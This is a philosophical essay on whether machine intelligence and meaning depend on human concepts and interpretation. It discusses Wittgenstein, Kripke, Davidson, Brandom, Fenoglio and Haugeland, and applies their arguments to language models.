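# Whether intelligence depends on human meaning, and what follows if machines have meanings of their own

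## Three claims about intelligence and three senses of meaning

Philosophers have long asked whether a machine could think. In the seventeenth century, Descartes allowed that someone might build a machine that imitated human speech, but he could not conceive of one that would give a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now give fitting answers on almost any subject. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a debate in which one researcher sees real intelligence in the same system that another considers a pattern-matching device, with no agreed way to settle who is right.

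Some philosophers hold that nothing can be intelligent, or mean anything by its words, unless it shares human concepts, practices or purposes. Others hold that a machine could have meanings that owe nothing to human interpretation, and perhaps concepts that people lack. Much of this disagreement is real, but some of it arises because words like "intelligent" and "meaning" have several senses.

### The basic vocabulary

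Some things are about other things, but most are not. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) compare the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" with the left sock that Alan Turing wore when he started his paper on computability. The sentence is about a tower and a city, while the sock was not about anything. Because the sentence represents the tower as being in the city, it can be true or false. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*, a term that has no special connection with intending to do something.

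The *content* of a state or sign is what it is about and what it conveys. The belief that it is raining, for example, has the content that it is raining. Content is more than the things a word picks out, as *Intentionality* (Speaks 2007) shows with an example adapted from Quine. If an animal with a heart is called a "cordate", an animal with kidneys is called a "renate", and every animal with one has the other, then both words pick out exactly the same animals. Yet "Dolly is a cordate" and "Dolly is a renate" differ in meaning. This matters for machines because, even if a detector lights up for all and only these animals, that does not settle whether its light means "heart" or "kidneys". A word can also have content when it refers to nothing, as the name "Zeus" does.

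A *concept* is a way of sorting things that a thinker can use in many different thoughts. Someone with the concept of a dog can believe that a dog is barking, hope that it is friendly and wonder whether wolves count as dogs. Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out the main views: a concept may be a symbol in the mind, an ability (such as telling cats from other things and drawing conclusions about them), or an abstract object, the meaning that a word expresses. Christopher Peacocke, who favours the third view, points out that there may be concepts human beings will never acquire, because of their intellectual limits or because the expanding sun will kill them first. He thinks this is hard to make sense of if concepts are symbols in somebody's mind. Defenders of mental symbols answer that a type of symbol can exist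 before any mind contains an instance of it. Both sides therefore allow for concepts that nobody has.

A *representation* is an internal state that a system uses to stand for something. According to Millière and Buckner, the state has to carry information about the thing, the information has to guide what the system does next, and the system must be able to get the thing wrong. Suppose that flies set off a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes do too. If the state represented whatever sets it off, it would represent flies-or-bees, and the frog could never make a mistake. Theories of representation therefore need to explain what a state is *supposed* to respond to.

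That is a job for *metasemantics*, which explains what makes a state or sign mean what it does. Semantics only states what the meanings are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) gives the analogy of an anthropologist who could describe a distant community's table manners in full and still wonder what about these people makes them follow those manners rather than others. Cappelen and Dever ask the same two questions about a machine. Their invented loan applicant, Lucie, receives a credit score of 550 from a neural network. If she asks what the number means, the bank can tell her that she is a poor risk. If she asks what *makes* it mean that, the bank struggles to answer. It can show her about 150,000 weighted connections, none of which looks like a judgment about her finances. It can also tell her that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases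 until its outputs matched the scores that human assessors had given. With other training data, the same program might have rated political affiliation instead.

A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict text. Training adjusts the numerical weights of its connections until it assigns high probability to the words that come next, such as "be" after "To be or not to". Developers usually then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. *Reinforcement learning* makes behaviour more likely when it scores well. The score comes from a person's judgement or from a rule, such as one that rewards winning a game. Unlike learning to predict human text, learning from a score doesn't require a system to match what people do, although someone still chooses the score.

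### Measurement, constitution and origin

With this vocabulary in hand, the statement that intelligence depends on human meaning turns out to be at least three statements.

One claim, about **measurement**, is that people call something intelligent when it does well by standards that people chose. People set the exams, pick the games, and decide what counts as a good answer according to their purposes. By itself, this claim describes how humans test and name things, and leaves open what happens inside the thing being tested. Psychologists distinguish performance on a task from the competence behind it, and Millière and Buckner apply this distinction to both successes and failures. A model may pass a benchmark because similar items appeared in its training text, or fail one for reasons unrelated to the ability in question.

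A much stronger claim, about **constitution**, is that nothing thinks unless it shares human concepts or practices. If that is right, a machine or extraterrestrial outside the human community does not think at all. This claim is easily confused with weaker ones. Philosophers have long argued over whether a creature without language can have concepts, but a thinker might need *some* language without needing a human one. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, takes the natural default to be that there is a vast range of possible languages, including some with expressive resources that no human language has. He also notes that theorists such as Donald Davidson have written as though every possible language must work, in the relevant respects, like the familiar ones.

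The claim about **origin** is the historical claim that today's systems took their content from human text. Several philosophers in Millière and Buckner's survey defend versions of it. On one view, causal chains already link the names in the training text to the people and places they name, and a model that picks up the names picks up the reference too. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald treat language models as a cultural technology whose outputs inherit their meaning from what people wrote. They also raise a difficulty for their own view. Models seem able to coin names for new things, such as the parts of a picture a model has just drawn in typed characters, and inheritance does not obviously explain how a name that nobody has used before gets its meaning. Some sceptics deny that text contains any meaning a model could inherit. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that text alone never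 supplies the connection between words and the world, so a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning from it.

People move between these claims without giving the separate argument that each step needs. The fact that humans write the tests does not establish that intelligence is resemblance to humans, and that conclusion would not by itself establish that an unhuman machine could not be intelligent. People also move too quickly from where a thinker's concepts came from to what gives them meaning. A student who learns chemistry from textbooks takes most of her chemical concepts from other people's writing, but nobody infers that her thoughts about acids mean something only because others read them that way. A language model may differ from the student in a relevant way, but the fact that both got their content from other people's writing does not show how. Millière and Buckner warn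 of a similar mistake, the redescription fallacy, in which someone concludes that a model can only predict text because its early training rewarded predicting text.

### What "its own meaning" could be

The phrase "a meaning of its own" is also ambiguous. It can refer to where a machine's meaning comes from, how far its content differs from ours, or whether anything matters to the machine.

*Derived meaning* is meaning that something has only because people use or interpret it that way, as with a road sign. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the example of the ink marks that spell "Napoleon was exiled to Elba", which are about Napoleon because they belong to a language that people use to talk about him. An encyclopedia is a similar case. If a computer used its text to answer typed questions, a naive user might feel that someone was there, but on the common view the computer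 would still be a tool.

Their best illustration is a vending machine that accepts US quarters. A coin of the right weight and size puts the machine into a physical state that "means" it has received a quarter. If a metal slug triggers that state, the machine has made a mistake. Suppose the machine then goes to Panama, where its new owners want it to accept the quarter-balboa, a coin that triggers the same state. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but it is now right to accept the balboa, which used to count as a slug, and wrong to accept a US quarter. The people around the machine always determined what the state meant and what counted as a mistake.

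*Autonomous meaning* is meaning that a system's states or signs have without depending on human interpretation. Philosophers usually call it original or intrinsic intentionality. Speaks reports that most recent theorists try to explain it by looking for the source of a thought's content in, for instance, what causes the thought or its biological function. They disagree with the view often attributed to Franz Brentano, who brought the subject into modern philosophy in 1874, that nothing else could explain it. A state could come from human training and still have autonomous meaning, provided its meaning does not depend on anyone interpreting it.

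Philosophers dispute whether anything has autonomous meaning. John Searle, whose Chinese room argument holds that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding, believes that some things do. Dennett and Haugeland describe the familiar move from "it is only our tool" to "no artefact could ever really mean anything" as a persuasive theme and not really an argument, and they favour approaches that also deny human thought a special status. Dennett elsewhere traces human intentionality to natural selection, which would make people something like the vending machine. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that street signs get their content from thoughts, whose own content does not come from the content of anything else. The paper adds that reversing the order would not help Dennett, because if thoughts got their content from language, then language would have the underived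 content.

*Alien content* is content that people do not or cannot express. These conditions differ greatly. People have no name for a disease that no doctor has noticed, but they could name it once someone noticed it. Content is alien because of how much it differs from human content, regardless of who or what it depends on. Eklund accordingly treats the question of how a machine's meanings relate to human ones as "orthogonal" to the question of whether the machine genuinely uses language. Familiar words can also have alien content. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, observe that a system could print an English sentence such as "Lucie is high risk" while its output meant something else, or something with no English equivalent.

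*Significance* is mattering to the system itself, as food matters to an animal. A system can have states about something that does not matter to it. A chess computer has states about the position on the board, and its programmers gave it the goal of winning, but on the common view, as Dennett and Haugeland describe it, that goal is artificial and derived. Cappelen and Dever likewise think that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires, though people build them to serve desires. It also seems possible for something to matter to a system that has no states about it. Nitrogen matters to a plant, but few would say that the plant has a belief about nitrogen.

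### Where the senses come apart

People confuse autonomous meaning and alien content more often than any other pair, perhaps because science fiction tends to present them together. Four cases show the difference between them. The table gives the verdict that each case suggests at first sight.

| Case | Autonomous meaning? | Alien content? | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A road sign | No | No | Very little |
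| A child's concept of a dog | Yes | No | Whether any thought has autonomous meaning |
| A bat's categories of echo | Yes | Yes | Whether these are concepts; whether people could express them |
| A data-mining tool's unnamed factor | Perhaps only derived | Yes | Both verdicts, and whether there is content at all |

Hardly anyone thinks a road sign means "stop" on its own, and that is as close to agreement as the subject gets. Speaks finds agreement "far from universal" on the general principle that language gets its meaning from minds.

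Dennett's doubts about original meaning apply to the child as much as to anyone. Defenders of the constitution claim have a different reservation, that the child has a concept of a dog only because she is growing up among people who use one. Her thought may therefore depend on a community even if it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

The bat gets a "yes" under autonomy because its sorting of echoes steers it towards a moth without anyone having to interpret it. But anyone who ties concepts to language will grant that the bat has representations and deny that it has concepts. The verdict on alien content is also open to challenge, because a zoologist can describe in English the acoustic features that the bat responds to. It is unclear whether such a description expresses the bat's content or only reports which sounds the bat treats alike, a problem similar to the one about hearts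 and kidneys.

The last row comes from Cappelen and Dever, who imagine a program that searches masses of data for the cause of falling lifespans and settles on a factor that no human word or phrase captures. People built the program to answer their own question, which suggests that any meaning its output has is derived from them. Eklund disputes the row's other verdict, that the meaning is alien. He reserves "alien" for differences of structure, and a language with a strange new predicate is still a language with predicates. A thoroughgoing sceptic rejects the whole row. Cappelen and Dever call such a sceptic Alfred and do not claim to have refuted him. Alfred compares the program to a pocket calculator, which says nothing even though people describe it as "saying" that 87 times 9 is 783.

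The table has no column for significance, and adding one would not separate it from autonomous meaning, because the two columns would match. Things matter to the child and the bat but, as far as anyone can tell, not to the road sign or the data-mining tool. We cannot tell from four examples whether significance and autonomous meaning go together by accident or because having meanings of one's own requires having something at stake.

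## Arguments that thought requires a shared language

The constitution claim needs an argument because few people find it obvious. A bat, for example, seems to manage without sharing human concepts or practices. The best-known arguments for the claim appeal to language and come from Ludwig Wittgenstein, Donald Davidson and Robert Brandom, each of whom tied thought or meaning to living among other speakers.

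None of these philosophers set out to prove that thinkers must be human. Their arguments might show that a thinker needs human company, or that it needs company of some sort, which other machines could perhaps provide. They might show only that a thinker must behave in a way that some interpreter could make sense of. People who quote these philosophers against machine intelligence tend to assume that the arguments show a need for human company, which is the hardest of these conclusions to establish.

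### Signs that only one person could understand

In section 243 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asked whether someone could have a purely private language, whose words refer to "what can only be known to the person speaking", so nobody else can understand them (quoted in Hauptli, 2012, *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations*). A diary in code would not qualify, because a clever reader could crack it.

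Suppose a man writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. On Tuesday he feels something and writes "S" again. If this sensation differs from the one he recorded last week, he has made a mistake. But he can compare it only with his memory of last week's, and he can check that memory only against his feeling that it is right. Wittgenstein compares this to buying a second copy of the morning paper to check that the first is accurate. Whatever seems right to the diarist will be right, so it makes no sense to call his use of "S" right or wrong.

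Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A sign has a meaning only if there is a difference between using it correctly and seeming to use it correctly.
2. In a language that only its speaker could understand, nothing makes that difference.
3. So the signs of such a language have no meaning.

The second premise is the weak one. A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that public checks ultimately depend on unchecked impressions, much as private ones do. A woman who asks a friend whether she has the right word for a colour must still trust that she hears the answer correctly. If nobody may rely on an unchecked impression, that counts against public language too.

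Even if the argument succeeds, it hardly applies to machines. An engineer can read every number inside a neural network. Understanding the numbers is much harder, but the network contains nothing that would be impossible for others to know. A code that one machine invented and used alone would be like the diary in cipher, which Wittgenstein never meant to rule out.

### What makes "plus" mean plus

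Saul Kripke turned Wittgenstein's remarks into a far more general problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Whether Wittgenstein would have accepted the result is a matter of long dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lays out the case. Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that the answer should have been 5. He has no quarrel with your arithmetic. He thinks you are wrong about what *you* have meant by "plus" all along, which was a different function called quus:

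x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic admits that his suggestion that you meant quus is wild, but he says that if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and he asks you to name that fact.

You might reply that you learned a rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all. The sceptic then asks what you meant by "count", since you might have meant "quount", which matches counting until the heaps get large. Any rule you use to explain the last one needs its own explanation.

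A more promising reply appeals to dispositions. On this view, you meant plus because you would have said 125 if anyone had asked, just as a glass that is never dropped is fragile because it would break if it were. Kripke makes three objections. First, your dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for you to take in before you die. Your dispositions therefore also fit a function that matches addition up to that point and then gives 5. Second, people have dispositions to make mistakes. If someone regularly answers 10 to "6 + 5" and 11 to "6 + 6", we want to say she adds badly, but on the dispositional account she is correctly computing some other function. Third, your dispositions determine what you *will* say, while meaning plus is supposed to determine what you *should* say.

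Defenders of dispositions reply to the first objection by idealising. They consider what you would say with unlimited memory and a very long life. Kripke answers that nobody knows what a person with such a brain would say, and that she might well go mad. Jerry Fodor thought this asked too much, since physicists can say how a gas would behave if its molecules took up no space without first working out everything else that would be true of such a gas. This seems a fair answer to the objection about finitude. It helps less with the woman who adds badly, because the theorist still has to say which of her dispositions to idealise and which to call errors, without assuming that she means plus.

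David Lewis proposed a different answer to the sceptic in 1983. He argued that some properties are more natural than others. Green things resemble one another, while things that are "green until the year 2100 and blue afterwards" have little in common. When someone's use of a word fits two candidates equally well, Lewis held, the word means the more natural one. "Plus" therefore means addition rather than quus, because quus has an arbitrary break at 57. Kripke had considered a similar appeal to simplicity and dismissed it on the grounds that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any such fact. This objection doesn't apply to Lewis, for whom naturalness is part of what *makes* the word mean addition. His view requires some properties to be more natural than others regardless of how anyone classifies them. If it is right, a solitary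 creature or machine could mean addition by "plus".

Kripke finds an answer in Wittgenstein, which he calls a sceptical solution and does not put forward as his own view. It gives up looking for a fact that makes "Jones means plus" true and asks when people are justified in saying it. A customer hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples", and the grocer counts out five red apples. If Jones's answers agree with other people's in enough cases like this, others can say that he means what they mean. A Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth has nobody to agree or disagree with him, so the remark has no use in his case. This is the step that brings in a community:

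1. No fact about an individual alone settles what she means.
2. People may still attribute meanings to one another, on the strength of agreement in use.
3. So talk of meaning applies only to members of a community.

Simon Blackburn replied that the community is no better off than Crusoe. Its dispositions are also finite, so all its sums fit the function that departs from addition at very large numbers. If whatever seems right to Crusoe is right, the same is true of the community. Wright (1984) allows that a "thinner" notion of correctness may survive, but likewise holds that the community has no better claim to objective meaning than the private linguist. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker add that a practice needs repetition over time but does not need many people. Crusoe can carve a tally of his goats, recount them in the morning and find that he was wrong.

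I think Blackburn's reply succeeds against the claim that a community supplies the missing fact.

 

A community does supply a second opinion, and the sceptical solution requires nothing more. It places no condition on what the members are made of. Kripke did discuss calculators, and he pointed out that whether a calculator has malfunctioned depends on what its designer wanted it to compute. But his example involves only a calculator and its designer. If a population of machines compared answers, rejected some of them and stopped relying on members whose answers kept diverging, the machines would treat one another much as the grocer treats his customers.

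Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true also applies to language models. A thousand copies of one model have the same weights and will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is little more evidence that they are right than agreement among a thousand copies of the same newspaper. A community can correct its members only if they make different mistakes.

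### The lion

Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it" (in the translation used in Schroeder's *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*). In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) takes this to mean that understanding depends on a shared practical background, which Wittgenstein called a form of life. On this reading, a listener could match the lion's words to its movements, but she would only be projecting familiar categories onto it.

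Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion if it could talk is odd support for the constitution claim, though it is often quoted for that purpose, because it describes a lion that talks and listeners who cannot understand it. In a separate note, Wittgenstein mentions people whom someone feels he will never understand, and gives Englishwomen as his example. Feeling this way about them is no reason to conclude that they have no thoughts. If the lion remark bears on machines at all, it allows for a speaker whose meaning we cannot grasp. It is a single sentence with no argument attached, and scholars disagree about what it means.

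### From translation to interpretation

Davidson would have doubted that the lion was talking. His reasons start from a thought experiment in W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) about a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", then tests the guess by saying "Gavagai?" in various situations and noting when people agree. She learns when they accept the sentence, but not whether the word refers to rabbits, to attached parts of rabbits or to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, because wherever she finds one of these she finds the others. She could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but she would first have to decide which local expression means "same", and by changing that decision she could keep a different translation of "gavagai".

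Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree, with no further fact to make one of them right. He called this the *indeterminacy of translation*. It extends the problem of the hearts and kidneys to a whole language.

Davidson kept Quine's linguist and changed her task. Instead of pairing foreign sentences with English ones, she tries to say under what conditions each sentence is true, and what the speaker believes. He called this *radical interpretation*. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, explains it with a speaker called Karla. If her sentence is "Es regnet", the interpreter proceeds as follows:

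1. She finds out which sentences Karla holds true. She can often tell that Karla accepts a sentence before knowing what it means.
2. She notes the circumstances. Karla holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby.
3. She runs into a difficulty. Karla accepts the sentence because of what it means *and* because of what she believes. It could mean that it is snowing, if Karla keeps mistaking rain for snow.
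4. She assumes that Karla is mostly right about her surroundings. Then the sentence most likely means that it is raining.
5. She works out what each word contributes, so that her theory also covers sentences Karla has never uttered, and she revises it wherever it leaves Karla with mistakes that nobody can explain.

The assumption in step 4 is the *principle of charity*. *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas) explains that Davidson later split it into correspondence, which takes the speaker's beliefs to be largely true, and coherence, which takes her to be largely rational. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) says that charity "is forced on us", because an interpreter who assumed that Karla was wrong about nearly everything could not say what she was wrong about.

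People do the same thing with speakers of their own language. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "yawl". If he has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably conclude that he uses the word differently from you, because then his belief about the boat is sensible.

An interpreter who follows the principle of charity attributes beliefs that are mostly true by her own standards. Any machine that people manage to interpret this way will therefore turn out to agree with them about most things. Some of that agreement comes from the method, so a successful interpretation is weaker evidence of a shared outlook than it seems.

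### A language that nobody could translate

Davidson used this account against the idea of a *conceptual scheme* wholly different from ours, meaning a system of concepts so foreign that no translation could reach it. His case against total failure of translation can be put like this:

1. Conceptual schemes go with languages, so a scheme wholly unlike ours would be a language that is largely true but that we cannot translate.
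2. We have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation.
3. So we can make no sense of such a scheme.

The second premise comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for German has to yield results such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that sentence translates the German, and without a translation we would have nothing to put there.

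Davidson also asks whether some other feature, such as the way it organises the world, could make an activity a language. He compares this to organising a closet. You can arrange the shoes and shirts in it, but you would be baffled if told to organise the closet itself and leave them alone. Similarly, to say that an alien language organises the world differently, we must already agree with its speakers about some of the things it organises. He then considers a chain of translations, in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. We would need to know that the Saturnian is translating. If he tells us so, we may begin to wonder whether we have translated his own words correctly.

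Davidson accepts that translation can fail in part, and that one language may have a predicate that nothing in another language matches. He thinks we can describe such a gap because so much of the translation around it succeeds. But when others think differently from us, no principle settles whether they have different concepts or merely different beliefs. He concludes that if we can't intelligibly say that conceptual schemes differ, we can't say that everyone shares a single scheme either, so we can't claim that the human scheme is the only one.

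Thomas Nagel answered him in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Nagel points out that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. He then imagines a world in which everyone is like this. They have a language, which we could translate into part of ours, and there are truths about electromagnetism that none of them can grasp. If a philosopher among them argued that nobody could have concepts beyond the reach of their language, she would be wrong. Nagel sees no reason to think that we are better placed to make that argument than she is.

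Nagel's example works well against any claim that nothing can be thought beyond what people can conceive, but less well against Davidson's argument about total failure of translation. The nine-year-olds could translate much of what a physicist says, including her remarks about apples, chairs and the weather, and could see that her mysterious talk helps her to build radios. They would have the shared background that Davidson requires, though with an enormous gap in it. So the example gives us thinkers far beyond our understanding who still share some of that background with us.

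Cappelen and Dever have two reasons for thinking that radical interpretation of an AI system may yield no translation. One is that we might recognise that the system is sorting objects intelligently but find that none of our categories sorts them in the same way. This is a weak objection to Davidson. An observer who can tell that the system is sorting objects, and which objects, has already interpreted quite a lot, and Davidson himself accepted that some predicates might have no match in our language.

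Their other reason, which they consider more important, is that the method may not apply. Interpretation looks for beliefs, desires and rational action, and a system could produce content without having any of these. Davidson would reply that such a system has no thoughts. Which side is right depends on whether a state can have content in a system that lacks beliefs, desires and rational action, and Davidson's argument assumes that it cannot.

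Davidson concludes that we could never "be in a position to judge" that others had concepts radically different from ours. This limits what we could find out. To conclude that such thinkers don't exist, he needs the further premise, which he accepted, that what no one could work out from all the relevant evidence is not part of meaning. Many philosophers reject that premise. Even if it is true, "no one" covers more than people, so a machine that baffled every human being would still meet this requirement for meaning if other machines could interpret it.

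### Why it might take two

Davidson also argued that thinkers need language, and that they get the idea of truth from talking to others. *Rational Animals*, a paper of his from 1982, contains the argument, which Ludwig sets out in three premises:

1. Any belief, desire or other thought with a content requires a background of beliefs.
2. To have a belief, a creature needs the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, it needs language.

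It follows that only creatures with language think. To explain the second premise, Davidson describes being surprised to find no coin in his pocket. He had believed there was one, and now sees that he was wrong. To be surprised in this way, he must understand that things may differ from how he believed them to be.

For the third premise, Davidson offers an analogy with surveying. Someone fixed in one spot can see the direction of a tree but not how far away it is. If she could move, she could take a second sighting and work out the distance by *triangulation*, using the angles and the length of her walk, which is the baseline. He thinks we get the idea of an objective world in a similar way, by comparing our view of a thing with another speaker's, with language as the baseline that connects the two.

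Young children are a problem for the second premise. Three-year-olds typically fail tests of whether they understand that another person can have a false belief, yet few parents doubt that a three-year-old believes there are biscuits in the tin. Infants who can't yet speak are a harder problem for Davidson, because he has to explain how a creature with no thoughts learns a language. He later admitted that we lack a good vocabulary for the stages between having no thoughts and thinking.

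Another argument concerns animals. Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat and barks at the wrong tree. The natural explanation is that the dog believes the cat is up there. Davidson asked what exactly the dog believes, for example whether it thinks of the tree as an oak or as the oldest tree in sight. The university notes *Donald Davidson* cite a similar doubt from Wittgenstein: we can say that a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects a beating tomorrow. Ludwig replies that this shows only that our concepts are finer than the dog's. Fahrenheit and Celsius give different numbers for the same temperature, and neither is the one true scale. Similarly, several descriptions of the dog's belief may serve equally well, but the dog still has a belief.

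Ludwig challenges the third premise by imagining someone who thinks she sees a man on a hillside. She walks towards him for two minutes and finds a withered tree. Men don't turn into trees, so she concludes that she was wrong. She has gained two points of view on one scene by herself, just as the surveyor in Davidson's analogy can by walking from one position to another.

Davidson later also used triangulation to explain what determines what a thought is about. Suppose a cow causes someone to think "There's a cow". The light bouncing off the cow, the activity in her eye, and whatever caused the cow also cause that thought. To determine which of these she is thinking about, Davidson adds a second person who responds to the same thing, and to whom she responds. The chains of causes leading to the two people cross at the cow, so the cow is what they are thinking about.

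Ludwig finds that a second person hardly helps to settle which cause a thought is about. When two people watch the news and gasp at the same moment, their gasps have a common cause in the picture on the screen, but also in the signal that produced the picture, the studio that sent the signal and the event that the cameras filmed. Any common cause has causes of its own, which the two viewers also share. This seems right. If a cow stands out from the rest of the causal chain behind a thought about it, the reason probably lies in how people interact with cows, and a lone herdsman interacts with them too.

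Triangulation does not require a human partner. *Rational Animals* even leaves open whether their origin is the only thing that keeps computers from being rational. In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson discussed Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a person in typed conversation. He objected that a judge who sees only typed words cannot tell whether the machine means anything by them, because she can't see how it connects them with things. He wanted her to watch the machine deal with the world they share.

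By this standard, two chatbots that only send each other text lack the third corner of the triangle, a shared object that both respond to. Two programs that repair the same piece of software come closer to meeting the standard, because both respond to the same failing test and one can report that the other has misjudged the cause. Davidson could still question whether their exchange is rich enough to count as communication, but he could not exclude them for being machines.

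### Keeping score

Brandom gives the social element a more fundamental role than Davidson does. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he holds that to say something is to make a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. Every player keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say, a practice he calls *scorekeeping*.

Suppose Ana tells Ben at a station, "The 9.15 to Leeds is cancelled." She has now *committed* herself to whatever follows from this, for example that nobody will reach Leeds on that train, and has ruled out saying that it is running ten minutes late. If Ben asks how she knows, she owes him a reason. She read it on the departures board, which *entitles* her to the claim. Ben adds the commitment and the entitlement to Ana's score. He may now tell other people about the train on her authority, and if they question him he can send them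 to her.

Then Cath points out that the board is still showing yesterday's trains. Ana loses her entitlement, and so does Ben, whose entitlement depended on hers. But Ana remains committed until she takes the claim back, which is why Cath can fairly complain that she wasn't entitled to make it. The score also differs from player to player. Once Cath sees the train pull in, she counts Ana as committed to something false, while Ana still takes it to be true. For Brandom, the distinction between what someone believes and what is true first appears in differences like this between players' scores.

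A parrot that squawks "cancelled" whenever the board flashes red has made no claim. It responds reliably, but for the parrot nothing follows from the squawk and nothing counts against it. The general argument is this:

1. A claim or thought has conceptual content because of its role in reasoning: what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out.
2. That role consists of commitments and entitlements, which exist only where players hold one another to them.
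3. So only players in such a game have thoughts with conceptual content.

Brandom accepts that animals and infants feel and respond but have no concepts until they can play the game. Anyone impressed by the example of Malcolm's dog will see this as a reason to doubt the second premise. The account may also be circular, because keeping score on Ana seems to require thoughts about Ana, and the game was supposed to explain thought. Brandom answers that scorekeeping begins as a skill, as when players punish a bad move before any of them can state the rule. Crusoe also remains a difficulty, because he can hold himself on Friday to what he carved on Monday, and it's not clear why that shouldn't count.

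Brandom opens the book by asking what would have to be true of dolphins, extraterrestrials or digital computers for us to count them among "us". He wants the answer to depend on what they can do. His argument therefore requires a community of reasoners but does not require them to be human.

### Standing that only people can give

Fenoglio's July 2026 paper builds on both Wittgenstein and Brandom and comes much closer to the view that meaning depends on people. He calls a conversation between a person and a language model "asymmetric" because only people decide whether the model's output is correct, only people are responsible for what happens when someone acts on it, and the output counts for something only if people take it up. If a chatbot wrongly tells Ben that his train is cancelled, Ben can call the answer false, but on Fenoglio's account the chatbot has broken no commitment, because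 it never made one.

A modern chatbot already outdoes the parrot, since it can list what follows from a cancellation and what would count as evidence for one. Fenoglio replies that his criterion is standing, so no behaviour could satisfy it, even a better model's. Someone has standing if others can challenge and sanction them and if they bear the consequences of losing others' trust. Fenoglio has a point, since a brilliant lawyer does not become a judge by getting better at law, but only when somebody appoints her. Yet a lawyer with no right to pass sentence can still think that the defendant is guilty. Fenoglio makes a good case that chatbots lack standing, but he needs Brandom's second premise to conclude that they lack content.

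Fenoglio then extends the account to machines that exchange messages only with one another. He says that without people, such a system is a signal-processing pipeline whose outputs have no meaning until a person receives them. In his view, even the conventions that groups of models develop among themselves depend on people to count as norms. This claim would rule out a community of machines, but it is the least well supported in the paper. Fenoglio relies on Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, in which no fact about an isolated system determines what it means. Machines that check, challenge and correct one another are not isolated. He adds that practices of the right kind are human practices, but this is not part of Wittgenstein's argument or Brandom's. He also leaves open whether artificial systems could acquire standing under future institutions.

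A new language community also probably does not need recognition from an existing one. Starting in the late 1970s, deaf children in Nicaragua's new special schools created a sign language together. Their teachers, who were trying to teach them Spanish, could not understand it. The children corrected one another's signs, and the signs had meaning without outsiders understanding them. A defender of Fenoglio can answer that these children already shared hunger, games and quarrels with everyone around them, which machines do not. That may be a good answer, but it bases the argument on the needs of living things rather than on a shared language.

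## Arguments that meaning requires needs and purposes

Some philosophers think that words and thoughts can mean something only to a creature for which things matter, as hunger matters to a child before she has a word for food. On their view, a computer understands nothing it prints because it has nothing to gain or lose. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn" (quoted in Lemelin 2025, *Haugeland's understanding*).

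### Embarrassment and horse races

Haugeland thought that understanding ordinary language sometimes takes more than background knowledge. Such knowledge is enough for a sentence like "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet." A listener knows at once that the raincoat was wet, since a wet bathtub would be no reason to leave a coat in it. His example of language that requires more was a story about a friend's pet rat. Frightened by a dog, the rat ran so far up the leg of the friend's jeans that she dared not take a step, and she had to pull them down in public to free it. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains Haugeland's view that a translator has to understand what is embarrassing about an episode to put an account of it into German, but computers have no sense of a self that shame or embarrassment could diminish.

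A current language model can translate the story and explain why it is funny. Lemelin accepts that today's systems meet the challenges that defeated the programs of Haugeland's time, but he rejects the idea that understanding comes from accumulating enough abilities. On his reading, which draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, nobody can understand anything without caring and being able to take responsibility, so a machine that lacks these doesn't understand even the sentence about the raincoat. This protects Haugeland's view from the success of chatbots. When programs bungled stories, their failures were evidence that something was missing, but if no performance could count as understanding, the view needs an argument that caring does something that knowledge can't.

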